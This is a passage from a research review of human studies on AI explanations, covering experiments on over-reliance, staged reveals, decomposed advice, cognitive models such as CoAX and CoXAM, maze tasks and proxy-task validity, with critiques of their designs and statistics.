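Other experiments have found that concept-based explanations help people detect an AI's biases. Müller and Klausing point out that those explanations usually isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on a medical scan, in a small patch of the image. Their own participants had to compare whole scenes and notice what stayed the same. This was still easier than real use in one respect, because the scenes repeated the same element exactly. A real AI's bias might be less exact, such as a tendency to favor rural scenes or sunny weather.

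The experiment may also be unfair to people. Train drivers learn a lot from the surroundings, so the background is relevant in real traffic, and a driver who preferred recurring backgrounds might have a good reason. The researchers avoided this problem by recruiting novices and using photographs from a railway testing facility, where backgrounds differed only in appearance.

Müller and Klausing see limits to internal validity as well as threats to external validity. Even when all four features matched, the people in the images still differed in identity and clothing. The experiment therefore can't show that participants want the closest possible match, though seeing the same person five times might have made them suspicious. The experiment also didn't include explanations with a consistently wrong feature, such as five people far from the tracks when the original person was close, so it can't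 show whether people treat random variation in an important feature differently from a systematic mistake about it.

### Telling people where an AI fails

Researchers can tell participants about an AI's weakness instead of leaving them to infer it from images. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) did this in two experiments, reported in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Participants had to keep control of a changing system with an AI's support. The researchers told only one of two groups about a specific weakness of the AI, meaning the situations in which it could make errors.

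The informed group performed better, particularly when the AI was wrong. Knowing about the weakness did not change how much people trusted the AI after they had worked with it. The second experiment was more demanding and added a group without AI support, which did worse than the groups that had it.

People can use this kind of content to decide when to do something different without understanding how the AI works, just as they can with the marks on doubtful cases in the 100-case example. It also takes little time during the task, because they learn it beforehand.

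But people who learn about a particular weakness also learn that the AI has weaknesses. The informed group might have done better because it knew where to look, or because any warning would have made it more careful. Both would help most when the AI was wrong. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that gets only a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, or a group that is warned about the wrong situation.

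The distinction matters because a warning can also do harm. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether a debugging exercise would help people estimate an AI's performance and rely on it appropriately. The results did not support the researchers' hypotheses, and the researchers advise caution about showing users an AI's weaknesses, because a bad first impression may lead people to reject good advice. A weakness tied to a recognizable situation might make people doubt the AI only there, while a general impression of unreliability makes them doubt it everywhere. That would reconcile this result with that of Rieger and colleagues, and the extra groups would test this guess.

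### Showing the answer before the explanation

A *staged-reveal* design separates the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer. Participants see the AI's answer first and then the explanation, and can revise their own answer after each. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this design with abstract visual puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the participant picks the missing panel.

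The 27 participants, all master's students, solved up to 16 puzzles each and earned 10 shekels for every correct answer. They first chose a panel alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the AI's answer and could revise their choice and rating. Finally they saw an explanation and could revise both again. The explanation was either a short text from a language model or a heatmap of the picture areas that had most affected the AI's answer.

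| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

The explanations showed no benefit even in the cases where the AI was wrong. Cohen and colleagues examined 206 trials in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%. The researchers caution that a sample this small could miss a real effect.

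These percentages also imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials, or 52%. Participants had read on the screen that it was right about 76% of the time. That figure roughly summarized the accuracy of two AI models, one of which had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles. The AI was presumably right more often when participants already agreed with it, but advice can change an answer only when they disagree. As in Cau and Spano's loan study, the stated accuracy was too high for the cases that mattered.

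Each participant was compared with themselves, so differences between people couldn't distort the result. But the explanation always came last, along with more time and a third chance to answer. People may become more confident just from going over a problem again. They may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already confirmed, which would hide the benefit of an explanation that might have helped if shown with the AI's answer. A group that got the third chance without an explanation would show whether the extra confidence came from the explanation's content.

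In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem of order by giving different groups different kinds of help from the start. They split 100 students into five groups and used ten puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and also seeing a text, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no reliable difference. With 20 students per group, the study could detect only large differences.

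The result changed when the researchers replaced the puzzles with verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
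| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%, and their advantage in accuracy held in comparisons with each of the other groups. The evidence on correcting errors is less certain because the article reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, probably by mistake.

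Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, since a reader can compare one argument with another. With the puzzles, students had to translate words back into shapes. This may be right, but different models explained the two kinds of problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, wrote the puzzle explanations and had sometimes needed help counting the shapes. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations, which may simply have been better. Having one strong model explain both kinds of problem would begin to separate these causes.

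### Separating the explanation from the detail of the advice

Besides reasons, an explanation often includes judgments about separate parts of a case. Suppose a bank's software shows a loan officer that it rates an applicant's income as risky but the payment history as fine. Knowing that these judgments conflict could change the officer's decision, whatever reasons the software gives for them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of verdicts and the presence of written explanations separately. In the study, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in real advertisements were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and the technical details. Half of the participants saw only this verdict. The other half saw *decomposed advice*,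 which added one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the details alone. Within each half, some participants also got a short written explanation for every verdict they saw.

The researchers chose advertisements so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the two partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to follow the AI, and disagreement was no reason to overrule it. The table gives the results per 100 decisions, 75 with a right verdict and 25 with a wrong one. (Small mismatches are due to rounding.)

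| Participants saw | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Overall and partial verdicts | 54.1 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| All verdicts, explained | 58.0 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Participants who saw more information followed the AI more. On average, those in the last row followed 7.2 more right verdicts than those in the first row and overruled 2.0 fewer wrong ones. This improved their scores because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The same change in behavior would have lowered their scores if the AI had usually been wrong. The improvement doesn't require participants to have been better at recognizing wrong verdicts, and the researchers found no evidence that they were. A participant who followed the AI every time would have scored 75.

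The explanations had a statistically significant effect on correct decisions (p = 0.025, one-sided test), but the partial verdicts did not (p = 0.074). The effects were similar in size, at 2.9 and 2.2 percentage points, so the study doesn't show that explanations work better than partial verdicts. It also found no reliable evidence that either works better when combined with the other.

In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, partial verdicts changed participants' behavior only when the two verdicts agreed. Participants then followed 80.0% of right verdicts, up from 70.8%, and overruled 25.0% of wrong ones, down from 37.5%. They seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both partial verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. The researchers had expected partial verdicts to help most when they disagreed, because a visible conflict might make people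 look harder at the car.

When the partial verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The AI was just as accurate in these cases, so participants who disregarded the disagreement were behaving sensibly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people would use disagreement that did predict errors. Participants also never found out whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't have learned what disagreement meant. The experiment is better evidence that people give too much weight to agreement than that they ignore warnings.

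### Format, length and instructions

These experiments all set out to change one thing, but they succeeded to different degrees.

| Experiment | Intended difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Klausing | Whether a feature recurs in the concept images | Little, though a recurring action was always walking |
| Rieger and colleagues | Knowledge of a specific weakness | Having received any warning |
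| Cohen and colleagues, staged puzzles | An explanation after the AI's answer | More time and a third chance to answer |
| Mishra and colleagues | Partial verdicts, explanations or both | The number of verdicts and texts to read |

The railway experiment controlled format and length best, because every explanation consisted of five images in the same layout. Such control is harder when one group gets an explanation and the other gets nothing. In the car experiment, participants who got decomposed advice with explanations read three texts per car, while those who got an explanation of only the overall verdict read one. The 3-point difference between these groups could come from the partial verdicts, the reasons for them or the amount of supporting text. A placebo text of the same length would help show whether the amount of text matters.

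In the staged puzzles, the format of the explanations also varied with the model. The texts explained the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the heatmaps explained those of a smaller network trained specifically on such puzzles. A difference between text and heatmaps could therefore reflect the presentation, the information or the quality of the answers. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues avoided this problem in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* by keeping the information in the counterfactuals the same and varying only how much control users had over them.

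Instructions are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the explanation on the screen. In the car experiment, participants with decomposed advice answered an extra comprehension question about the partial verdicts, which may have drawn attention to those verdicts. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, the instructions were the explanation, and people used what they learned there about a specific weakness. The railway participants, however, apparently made no use of a general warning about concept images that are too similar.

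The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a railway experiment could test whether it matters how specific the warning is. Half the participants would learn that this AI may be recognizing the location instead of the danger, and the other half would get only the general warning. If recurring backgrounds lowered the ratings only in the first group, that would indicate that people can read the images well enough but need to know what to look for. If the backgrounds made no difference in either group, the problem would more likely lie in the images or in the way people rate an AI.

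## Testing models of how people reason with explanations

The railway participants hardly objected when every concept image had the same background. They may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed it and not minded. Average ratings can't distinguish these two processes. To tell them apart, a researcher can write each process as a model that gives the probability of every possible answer on every trial, and compare how well the models fit participants' answers.

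A controlled task makes it possible to predict participants' answers because the researcher knows which cases each participant has seen, in what order, and what each explanation conveyed. To model a loan officer, the researcher would also need data on years of earlier applications. The aim is to predict the answers people will actually give, whereas the ideal-reasoner benchmark of Guo and colleagues gives the best score anyone could reach.

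A common way to score a model is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer. When a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the penalty is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the participant says yes and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the participant says no. Always giving both answers 50% results in a penalty of 0.69 per answer, so a useful model has to average less than that.

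A model with many adjustable numbers can get a low penalty by fitting chance patterns in the data. Researchers can guard against this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which doubles the total penalty and adds ln(n) for each adjustable number, where n is the number of answers. A lower BIC is better. They can also use cross-validation, adjusting the model on some of the data and scoring it on the rest.

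### Assuming that the AI thinks as people do

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by assuming the AI will decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and lean toward the answer whose explanation it most resembles.

The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. For an image x, a saliency map e and a possible answer c, the belief that the AI answered c is:

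P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is the person's belief before seeing the map, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. The term p(e | c, x) is the probability that the person would have given this map as the explanation for answer c:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[ −λ (1 − similarity) ]

The similarity measures how closely the AI's map matches the areas that people consider important for that answer. It is 0 if the two don't overlap and 1 if they have the same pattern. The number λ, the only one the researchers had to adjust, sets how quickly the probability falls as the maps diverge.

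For one image, participants had to say whether the AI had answered "toaster" or "quill." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant starts out 70% sure of "toaster," that the AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the areas the participant would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to those for a quill, and that λ is 4. Seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)) ≈ 7.4, which raises the participant's belief in "quill" from 30% to 76%.

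Yang and colleagues measured each part of the formula with different people, using 89 images. The image classifier ResNet-50 had labeled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For the starting beliefs, 41 participants guessed the AI's answer without a map, always choosing between the true label and a wrong one. Another 65 marked the areas they considered important for the true label, and 72 others did the same for the wrong one. Finally, 46 participants guessed the AI's answer with the map, and the model had to predict their guesses. The table shows how often guesses matched the AI's answer.

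| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 86% | 33% |
| With the map | 83% | 47% |
| With the map, predicted by the model | 84% | 45% |

The maps helped people recognize when the AI had made a mistake, and the model reproduced this effect even though it had no information about which answers were mistakes. Across individual images, its predictions correlated strongly with people's guesses (ρ = 0.86).

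That correlation overstates the support for the theory, because the model starts from beliefs that the researchers measured directly. A stricter test compares it with a model that ignores the map and uses only the starting beliefs. The full model did slightly better, with a mean squared error 0.014 lower (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). A version that added up the differences between the two maps pixel by pixel kept about two-thirds of this gain. The evidence that people compare maps is therefore stronger than the evidence that they compare them in the particular way the theory proposes.

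Participants who saw no map expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people project their own beliefs onto the AI, but people may also just think that image classifiers are usually accurate. Most of the images were easy for people, so both ideas lead to the same guesses. Testing images that people get wrong would distinguish the two ideas. The alcohol experiment from Trinity College Dublin gives the theory some support, because participants kept predicting what they themselves believed even after watching the app get 16 cases wrong.

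The drawings are another weak point, because the researchers asked only one of the two groups about an explanation. They asked that group to enclose the areas they thought "the robot" had attended to, and the other group to enclose the object named by the true label.

### Strategies for reading scores

Yang and colleagues' theory covers one way of reasoning. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) allowed for several in *CoAX*, and began by asking people to think aloud. Twenty university students did forward simulation, predicting an AI's output from five inputs, such as a wine's alcohol and sulphates. Some saw no explanation. Others saw *attribution* scores, which show how strongly each input counted for or against the AI's answer, or *importance* scores, which leave out everything that counted against it.

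| Strategy | What the person does | When people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Picks a few inputs that seem to matter in general, and recalls similar cases | Without an explanation, or when ignoring one |
| Salient features | Picks the inputs with the highest scores in this case, and recalls cases with similar values | With importance scores |
| Attribution sum | Adds up the evidence for each answer | With attribution scores, or with importance scores and directions guessed from memory |
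| Importance categorization | Recalls cases with similar scores and ignores the values of the inputs | With importance scores |

Importance categorization is a mistake, because alcohol can matter a lot in both strong and weak wines. When the researchers took an explanation away, students tried to remember or reconstruct what it would have shown.

CoAX turns each strategy into a calculation. In the strategies that rely on memory, each past case gets a weight:

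weight = exp(−α × distance) / √(time since the person saw the case)

The distance measures how much the case differs from the new one on the inputs the person attends to, and α sets how much these differences matter. The model drops cases that are too old. The probability of an answer is then the share of the total weight that belongs to cases with that answer.

Suppose a participant sees importance scores of 0.6 for alcohol, 0.2 for sulphates and zero for everything else, and remembers two earlier wines. All values run from 0 to 1.

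| | Alcohol | Sulphates | AI's answer | Time since seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wine | 0.8 | 0.6 | ? | |
| Wine A | 0.8 | 0.8 | Type 2 | 4 |
| Wine B | 0.6 | 0.6 | Type 1 | 1 |

A participant using salient features compares the wines on alcohol and sulphates together. The average squared difference from the new wine is 0.02 for both wines, so they are equally similar to it. With α = 20, wine A gets a weight of exp(−0.4)/√4 = 0.34, and wine B gets exp(−0.4)/√1 = 0.67 because it is more recent. The probability of answering "Type 2" is 0.34/(0.34 + 0.67), or about 33%, so the participant is more likely to give the more recent wine's type.

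A participant using the attribution sum considers one input at a time. Wine A had the same alcohol level and was Type 2, so alcohol counts 0.6 toward Type 2. Wine B had the same sulphates and was Type 1, so sulphates count 0.2 against it. CoAX converts the total, 0.4, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−ζ × total)), where ζ is another adjustable number. With ζ = 3, the probability of "Type 2" is 77%.

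If the participant answers "Type 2," the penalty is 1.10 for salient features and 0.26 for the attribution sum. One answer is weak evidence, but a series of answers can show which strategy fits better.

Rawshan and colleagues collected such answers from 335 online participants, after excluding 165 who failed questions about the display. Each participant worked with data on wine, forests or people's incomes. In each of two sessions, they practiced on 10 cases with feedback, then predicted the AI's output 18 times with the explanation and 18 times without it. The table shows how often their predictions were correct.

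| Scores seen in practice | Shown in the test? | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Yes | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance | Yes | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attribution | No | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance | No | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | No | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The forest data came with SHAP scores, which add up to the model's output, so participants could largely get the answer by adding them. The high scores in the top row therefore don't show that people understood the AI. Once the SHAP scores were removed, these participants did no better than those who had never seen an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues write that, in general, people who had practiced with explanations did better afterwards without them, but only one of their six statistical comparisons supports this, the one for importance scores on the wine data.

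To find out which strategy each participant used, the researchers fitted every strategy to the 18 answers in each part of the test and kept the one that fitted best. When participants saw importance scores, the best fit was the attribution sum in 37% to 39% of sessions, depending on the data, salient features in 18% to 37%, and the strategy that ignores the explanation in 22% to 35%. Average accuracy could not have shown this split, which suggests giving people who ignore the scores a reason to look at them and showing the directions to people who guess them wrongly.

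The researchers compared CoAX with three general-purpose machine learning models (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor model and a small neural network) trained on the same practice cases. The table shows the average penalty per answer.

| | No explanation | Importance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAX | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Best of the three rivals | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

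CoAX had the lowest penalty throughout, but it was also more flexible, with a choice of strategies and about three adjustable numbers for each, all to fit 18 answers. BIC should correct for some of this flexibility, and the printed BIC values are less favorable to CoAX. For attribution, CoAX scores 25.7, worse than the neural network (21.3), the nearest-neighbor model (22.3) and even a coin toss (25.0), although the table marks CoAX as the best. These figures may contain an error, because a penalty of 0.31 and three adjustable numbers would give a BIC of about 20. Until someone resolves this, the claim that CoAX describes individuals better than its rivals is uncertain.

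Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to simulate experiments that nobody has run with real people. The simulations predict, for example, that showing more inputs will make people less accurate without an explanation but more accurate with attribution scores. Running these experiments would be a useful test of the model, because the participants' answers could not have influenced its settings.

### Rules or weights

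Attribution scores explain one case at a time. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used the same approach to compare two explanations of a whole model. One was a decision tree, which people follow to an answer by checking a series of thresholds, such as whether the alcohol is above 11%. The other was a list of weights, with which people multiply each input by its weight and add the results.

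Twenty-four students described how they used the explanations. With the tree, they followed the branches from the top. With the weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others formed an impression of which inputs were high and which way those inputs pushed the AI's answer. The students also had to change one input to change the AI's answer. Some worked backward from the weights or moved an input across a threshold in the tree, while others just repeated a change they had made before.

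The resulting model, CoXAM, includes a choice between strategies. Each has a value:

value = probability of success − γ × expected time

The number γ is how much accuracy a second of thinking is worth. If a second is worth one percentage point of accuracy, a strategy that is two seconds faster is worth choosing even if it is slightly less accurate. For participants who saw both kinds of explanation for wine, the model scored following the tree higher than forming an impression from the weights. Following the tree took an estimated 9.1 seconds, while forming an impression took 11.1 seconds and was slightly more accurate.

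In the main study, 340 online participants worked with data on wine or mushrooms. When the researchers hid the tree, accuracy in predicting the AI fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no reliable difference. With the explanations on screen, participants predicted the AI more accurately with the tree than with the weights for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). Without them, people who had learned the weights did better for wine than those who had learned the tree (72.3% against 63.9%).

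CoXAM suggests that the drop occurs because following a tree from memory requires repeatedly recalling an input, its threshold and the next branch, and one failure can ruin the answer. A general impression that alcohol pushes toward Type 2 is easier to remember. This would matter at a bank where officers read about the AI in training but don't have the explanation in front of them later. The tree worked better for mushrooms, but the mushroom data were less linear and the tree was also slightly smaller, so the study can't show which difference was responsible.

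People found it harder to change the AI's answer than to predict it. For wine, they succeeded in changing it 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. This was partly because the tree only approximated the AI, so moving a wine across a threshold in the tree often didn't change the AI's answer.

CoXAM predicted individual answers only slightly better than a coin toss. Over 40 answers, its average BIC per participant ranged from 48.8 to 54.1, depending on the data and the explanation, compared with 55.5 for a coin toss (lower is better). For the mushroom data with the tree explanation, a simpler model that applied the tree and made occasional random errors had a better BIC than CoXAM (47.1 against 52.5). Some of the other rival models did worse than a coin toss, so CoXAM's advantage over them means little.

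### When people bother to check

These models concern how people work out what the AI will answer, but someone deciding whether to accept a flag needs to know whether the answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) draws this distinction and cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify the AI's answer.

Even when an explanation lets people check the AI's answer, they may not make the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People can accept the answer without effort, or they can work to check it or solve the problem themselves. They will check more often if checking is easy or if a right answer is worth more. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking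 much easier.

The researchers varied the effort required by using mazes of three sizes, each with four possible exits. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide and high, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also showed its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely enough could see the mistake.

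| What the researchers varied | Comparison | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Highlighted path or no path, easy mazes | No difference |
| Difficulty | Highlighted path or no path, medium mazes | No reliable difference |
| Difficulty | Highlighted path or no path, hard mazes | Lower with the path |
| Effort of reading | Highlighted path or written directions, medium and hard mazes | Lower with the highlighted path |
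| Reward | 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze, hard mazes | Lower with 50 cents |

The results fit the account except for medium mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help. On the scale of their statistical model, the estimated reduction was 0.16 for easy mazes, 0.92 for medium ones and 1.74 for hard ones. The estimate for medium mazes was too imprecise to rule out zero, but it lies between the other two, as the account implies, so this result is not strong evidence against the account.

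The comparison with written directions ("left, up, right") separates content from format unusually well, because both versions conveyed the same path, but participants had to map the written directions onto the maze themselves. The written directions were correct and complete but too tedious to use, and in an exploratory analysis they had no detectable benefit over no explanation.

The researchers also tried to make mistakes as obvious as possible by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could be several percent. More importantly, a system would have to detect its mistake before it could color it, and it could then correct the answer instead.

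In the last experiment, 76 participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 if they also got the explanation. The pay offered with the explanation went down each time they chose it and up each time they turned it down. After five choices, the offer showed roughly how much pay they would give up for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. Credits were worth twice as much in the medium mazes, so the difference in money between medium and easy mazes was even larger.

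This measurement also helps with a weakness of the account. Vasconcelos and colleagues use the account to explain why earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that in one study with two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text was too easy, while the explanations of LSAT questions were too complicated. But the account can fit almost any result if researchers judge how much effort was involved only after seeing the result. They could instead measure how much people would pay for an explanation, then use that price to predict whether it will reduce over-reliance.

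None of the maze experiments recorded whether people checked the answers. Participants may have accepted fewer wrong answers because they decided to follow the path, or because a bright line through a wall caught their eye. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study that recorded which evidence documents people opened. Of its 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants still followed the AI in about 36% of the cases where it was wrong. Opening a document takes little effort, and it doesn't guarantee that someone reads it carefully or draws the right conclusion.

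Some help also seems to replace checking rather than make it easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers with the source document at hand. Compared with having the document alone, adding a language model's explanation made them rely on the answers more, while adding TopK, a tool that took over part of the search for information, made them rely on the answers less. The study did not test the cost-benefit account, but it suggests that the account should distinguish help with finding evidence from a ready-made argument for accepting the answer.

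### Predicting new people and new data

The strongest support for a model comes from predicting answers that were not used to build it. Yang and colleagues adjusted λ on 88 images and predicted the answers for the remaining one, repeating this for every image. They also predicted the guesses of one group from the beliefs and drawings of others. Predicting the effect of a new saliency map this way requires first asking people for guesses and drawings, so it would often be quicker to show people the map and see what they conclude.

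CoAX passed a weaker test, because the researchers chose each participant's strategy and settings using the same answers on which they then scored the model. The strategies that 20 students used also described most of the 335 online participants, on three kinds of data, although random guessing fitted 14.2% of them best. Simulated participants were about as accurate as real ones in each condition (r = 0.99), but they used the strategies and settings already fitted to the real ones. Each participant completed two sessions, so the researchers could have fitted the model to one session and tested it on the other. CoXAM learned how to choose between strategies from other datasets, which better tests whether that part carries over, but its settings for each person also came from the answers it had to match.

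Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted only the direction of each difference, not individual answers. But they registered most of these predictions in advance, and the benefit of the highlighted path in hard mazes appeared again in a new sample of 114 people. These results don't show whether a similar benefit would appear in tasks other than mazes.

Fitting a strategy to someone's answers may also identify the wrong one when several strategies lead to the same answer. For the income data, participants whom CoAX classified as using importance categorization, the mistaken strategy, were not reliably less accurate than those using any other strategy. Their individual answers may still have differed, but only cases such as the wine in the worked example clearly distinguish the strategies. Researchers could select more such cases. They could also simulate people with known strategies and check how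 often the fitting procedure identifies the right strategy, but neither article by Rawshan and colleagues reports such a check.

None of the participants in these experiments were professionals making decisions at work. Rawshan and colleagues deliberately chose subjects their participants knew little about, and mazes require no expertise. A loan officer can trust the AI's flag or study the explanation, but can also judge the application from experience. A model of that decision would have to represent both what the officer thinks the AI will answer and what the officer thinks is true, as Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge.

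Professionals may also want help deciding whether to use a tool at all, which none of these models includes. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of predictions for individual patients. Their lack of time fits the cost-benefit account. But the clinicians asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, which would help them decide whether to use it.

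## Do results from artificial tasks predict results on real ones?

The maze experiments don't show whether a bank's loan officers would behave in the same way. To find out, researchers have to run an artificial task and a more realistic one with similar explanations and compare the results. Few have done this. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a task in which people predicted an AI's answer with one in which they made a decision with the AI's help, and found that people preferred different explanations in the two tasks.

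### Predicting an AI's answer or using it

Both experiments used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, participants saw the plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the "actual task", as Buçinca and colleagues call it, other participants saw the plate, the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and made the decision themselves.

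An *inductive* explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and participants had to infer what the similarity implied. A *deductive* explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Participants who saw explanations got each type for half of the plates. Either type could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI listed avocados and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

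The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the actual task. Of the 102, 65 saw explanations, 19 saw only recommendations and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
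| **Actual task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The differences in trust were small but went in opposite directions. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

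The two tasks' results differed more on trust than on accuracy. Neither task showed a reliable difference in overall accuracy between the explanation types. In the actual task, similar plates helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes than ingredient lists did. The proxy task did not show this advantage, but a designer who followed its trust and preference ratings would still have chosen similar plates, while one who followed the actual task's ratings would have chosen ingredient lists. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against choosing explanations by ratings than against proxy tasks.

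Accuracy in the proxy task was also a poor measure of understanding. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have predicted about 75% of the AI's decisions correctly by ignoring the explanations and assuming that the AI was right, but they predicted only 64% correctly.

### A different question or a different setting?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that proxy tasks may not predict what happens in realistic settings. Their two experiments, however, took place in nearly the same setting, online with lay people, the same photographs and a simulated AI. The researchers count the actual task as application-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition tool. But the participants were paid $5 to judge 24 photographs and weren't choosing what to eat. The experiments show that changing the question can change the results, but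 provide little evidence about the effect of an artificial setting.

The researchers suggest that people who have to predict the AI's answer study the explanation, so they prefer the type that takes less effort to use. Participants in the proxy task did rate the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5). In the researchers' account, people who only have to decide about the plate can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They may even take the list as a sign that the AI is competent.

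This account fits the higher trust in the lists and the larger number of mistakes people accepted, but Buçinca and colleagues report no ratings of mental demand from the actual task and didn't record whether people read the explanations. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content, which gave them a different basis for judging the AI.

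A third study offers some support for the effort account. Eleven people did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. But most of these participants were graduate students, which may also explain the difference.

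Predicting an AI's answer and judging whether it is correct also require different knowledge. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that an explanation computed only from the model can help people predict the AI's answer even if they know nothing about the subject. They also prove that such an explanation can't help people judge an answer they can already see unless they have relevant knowledge of their own.

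Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball," the alien can learn that the AI associates this string of letters with sports. The alien could then do well in forward simulation, but could not tell whether the association makes sense.

Participants who judged the plates did have relevant knowledge. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error a person could notice by comparing the photographs. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes the same kind of reasoning in people thinking aloud, who used their own knowledge to judge whether the example cases they saw really were similar. A proxy task that doesn't require this judgment can't show which explanation supports it best.

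### From an investment game to apartment prices

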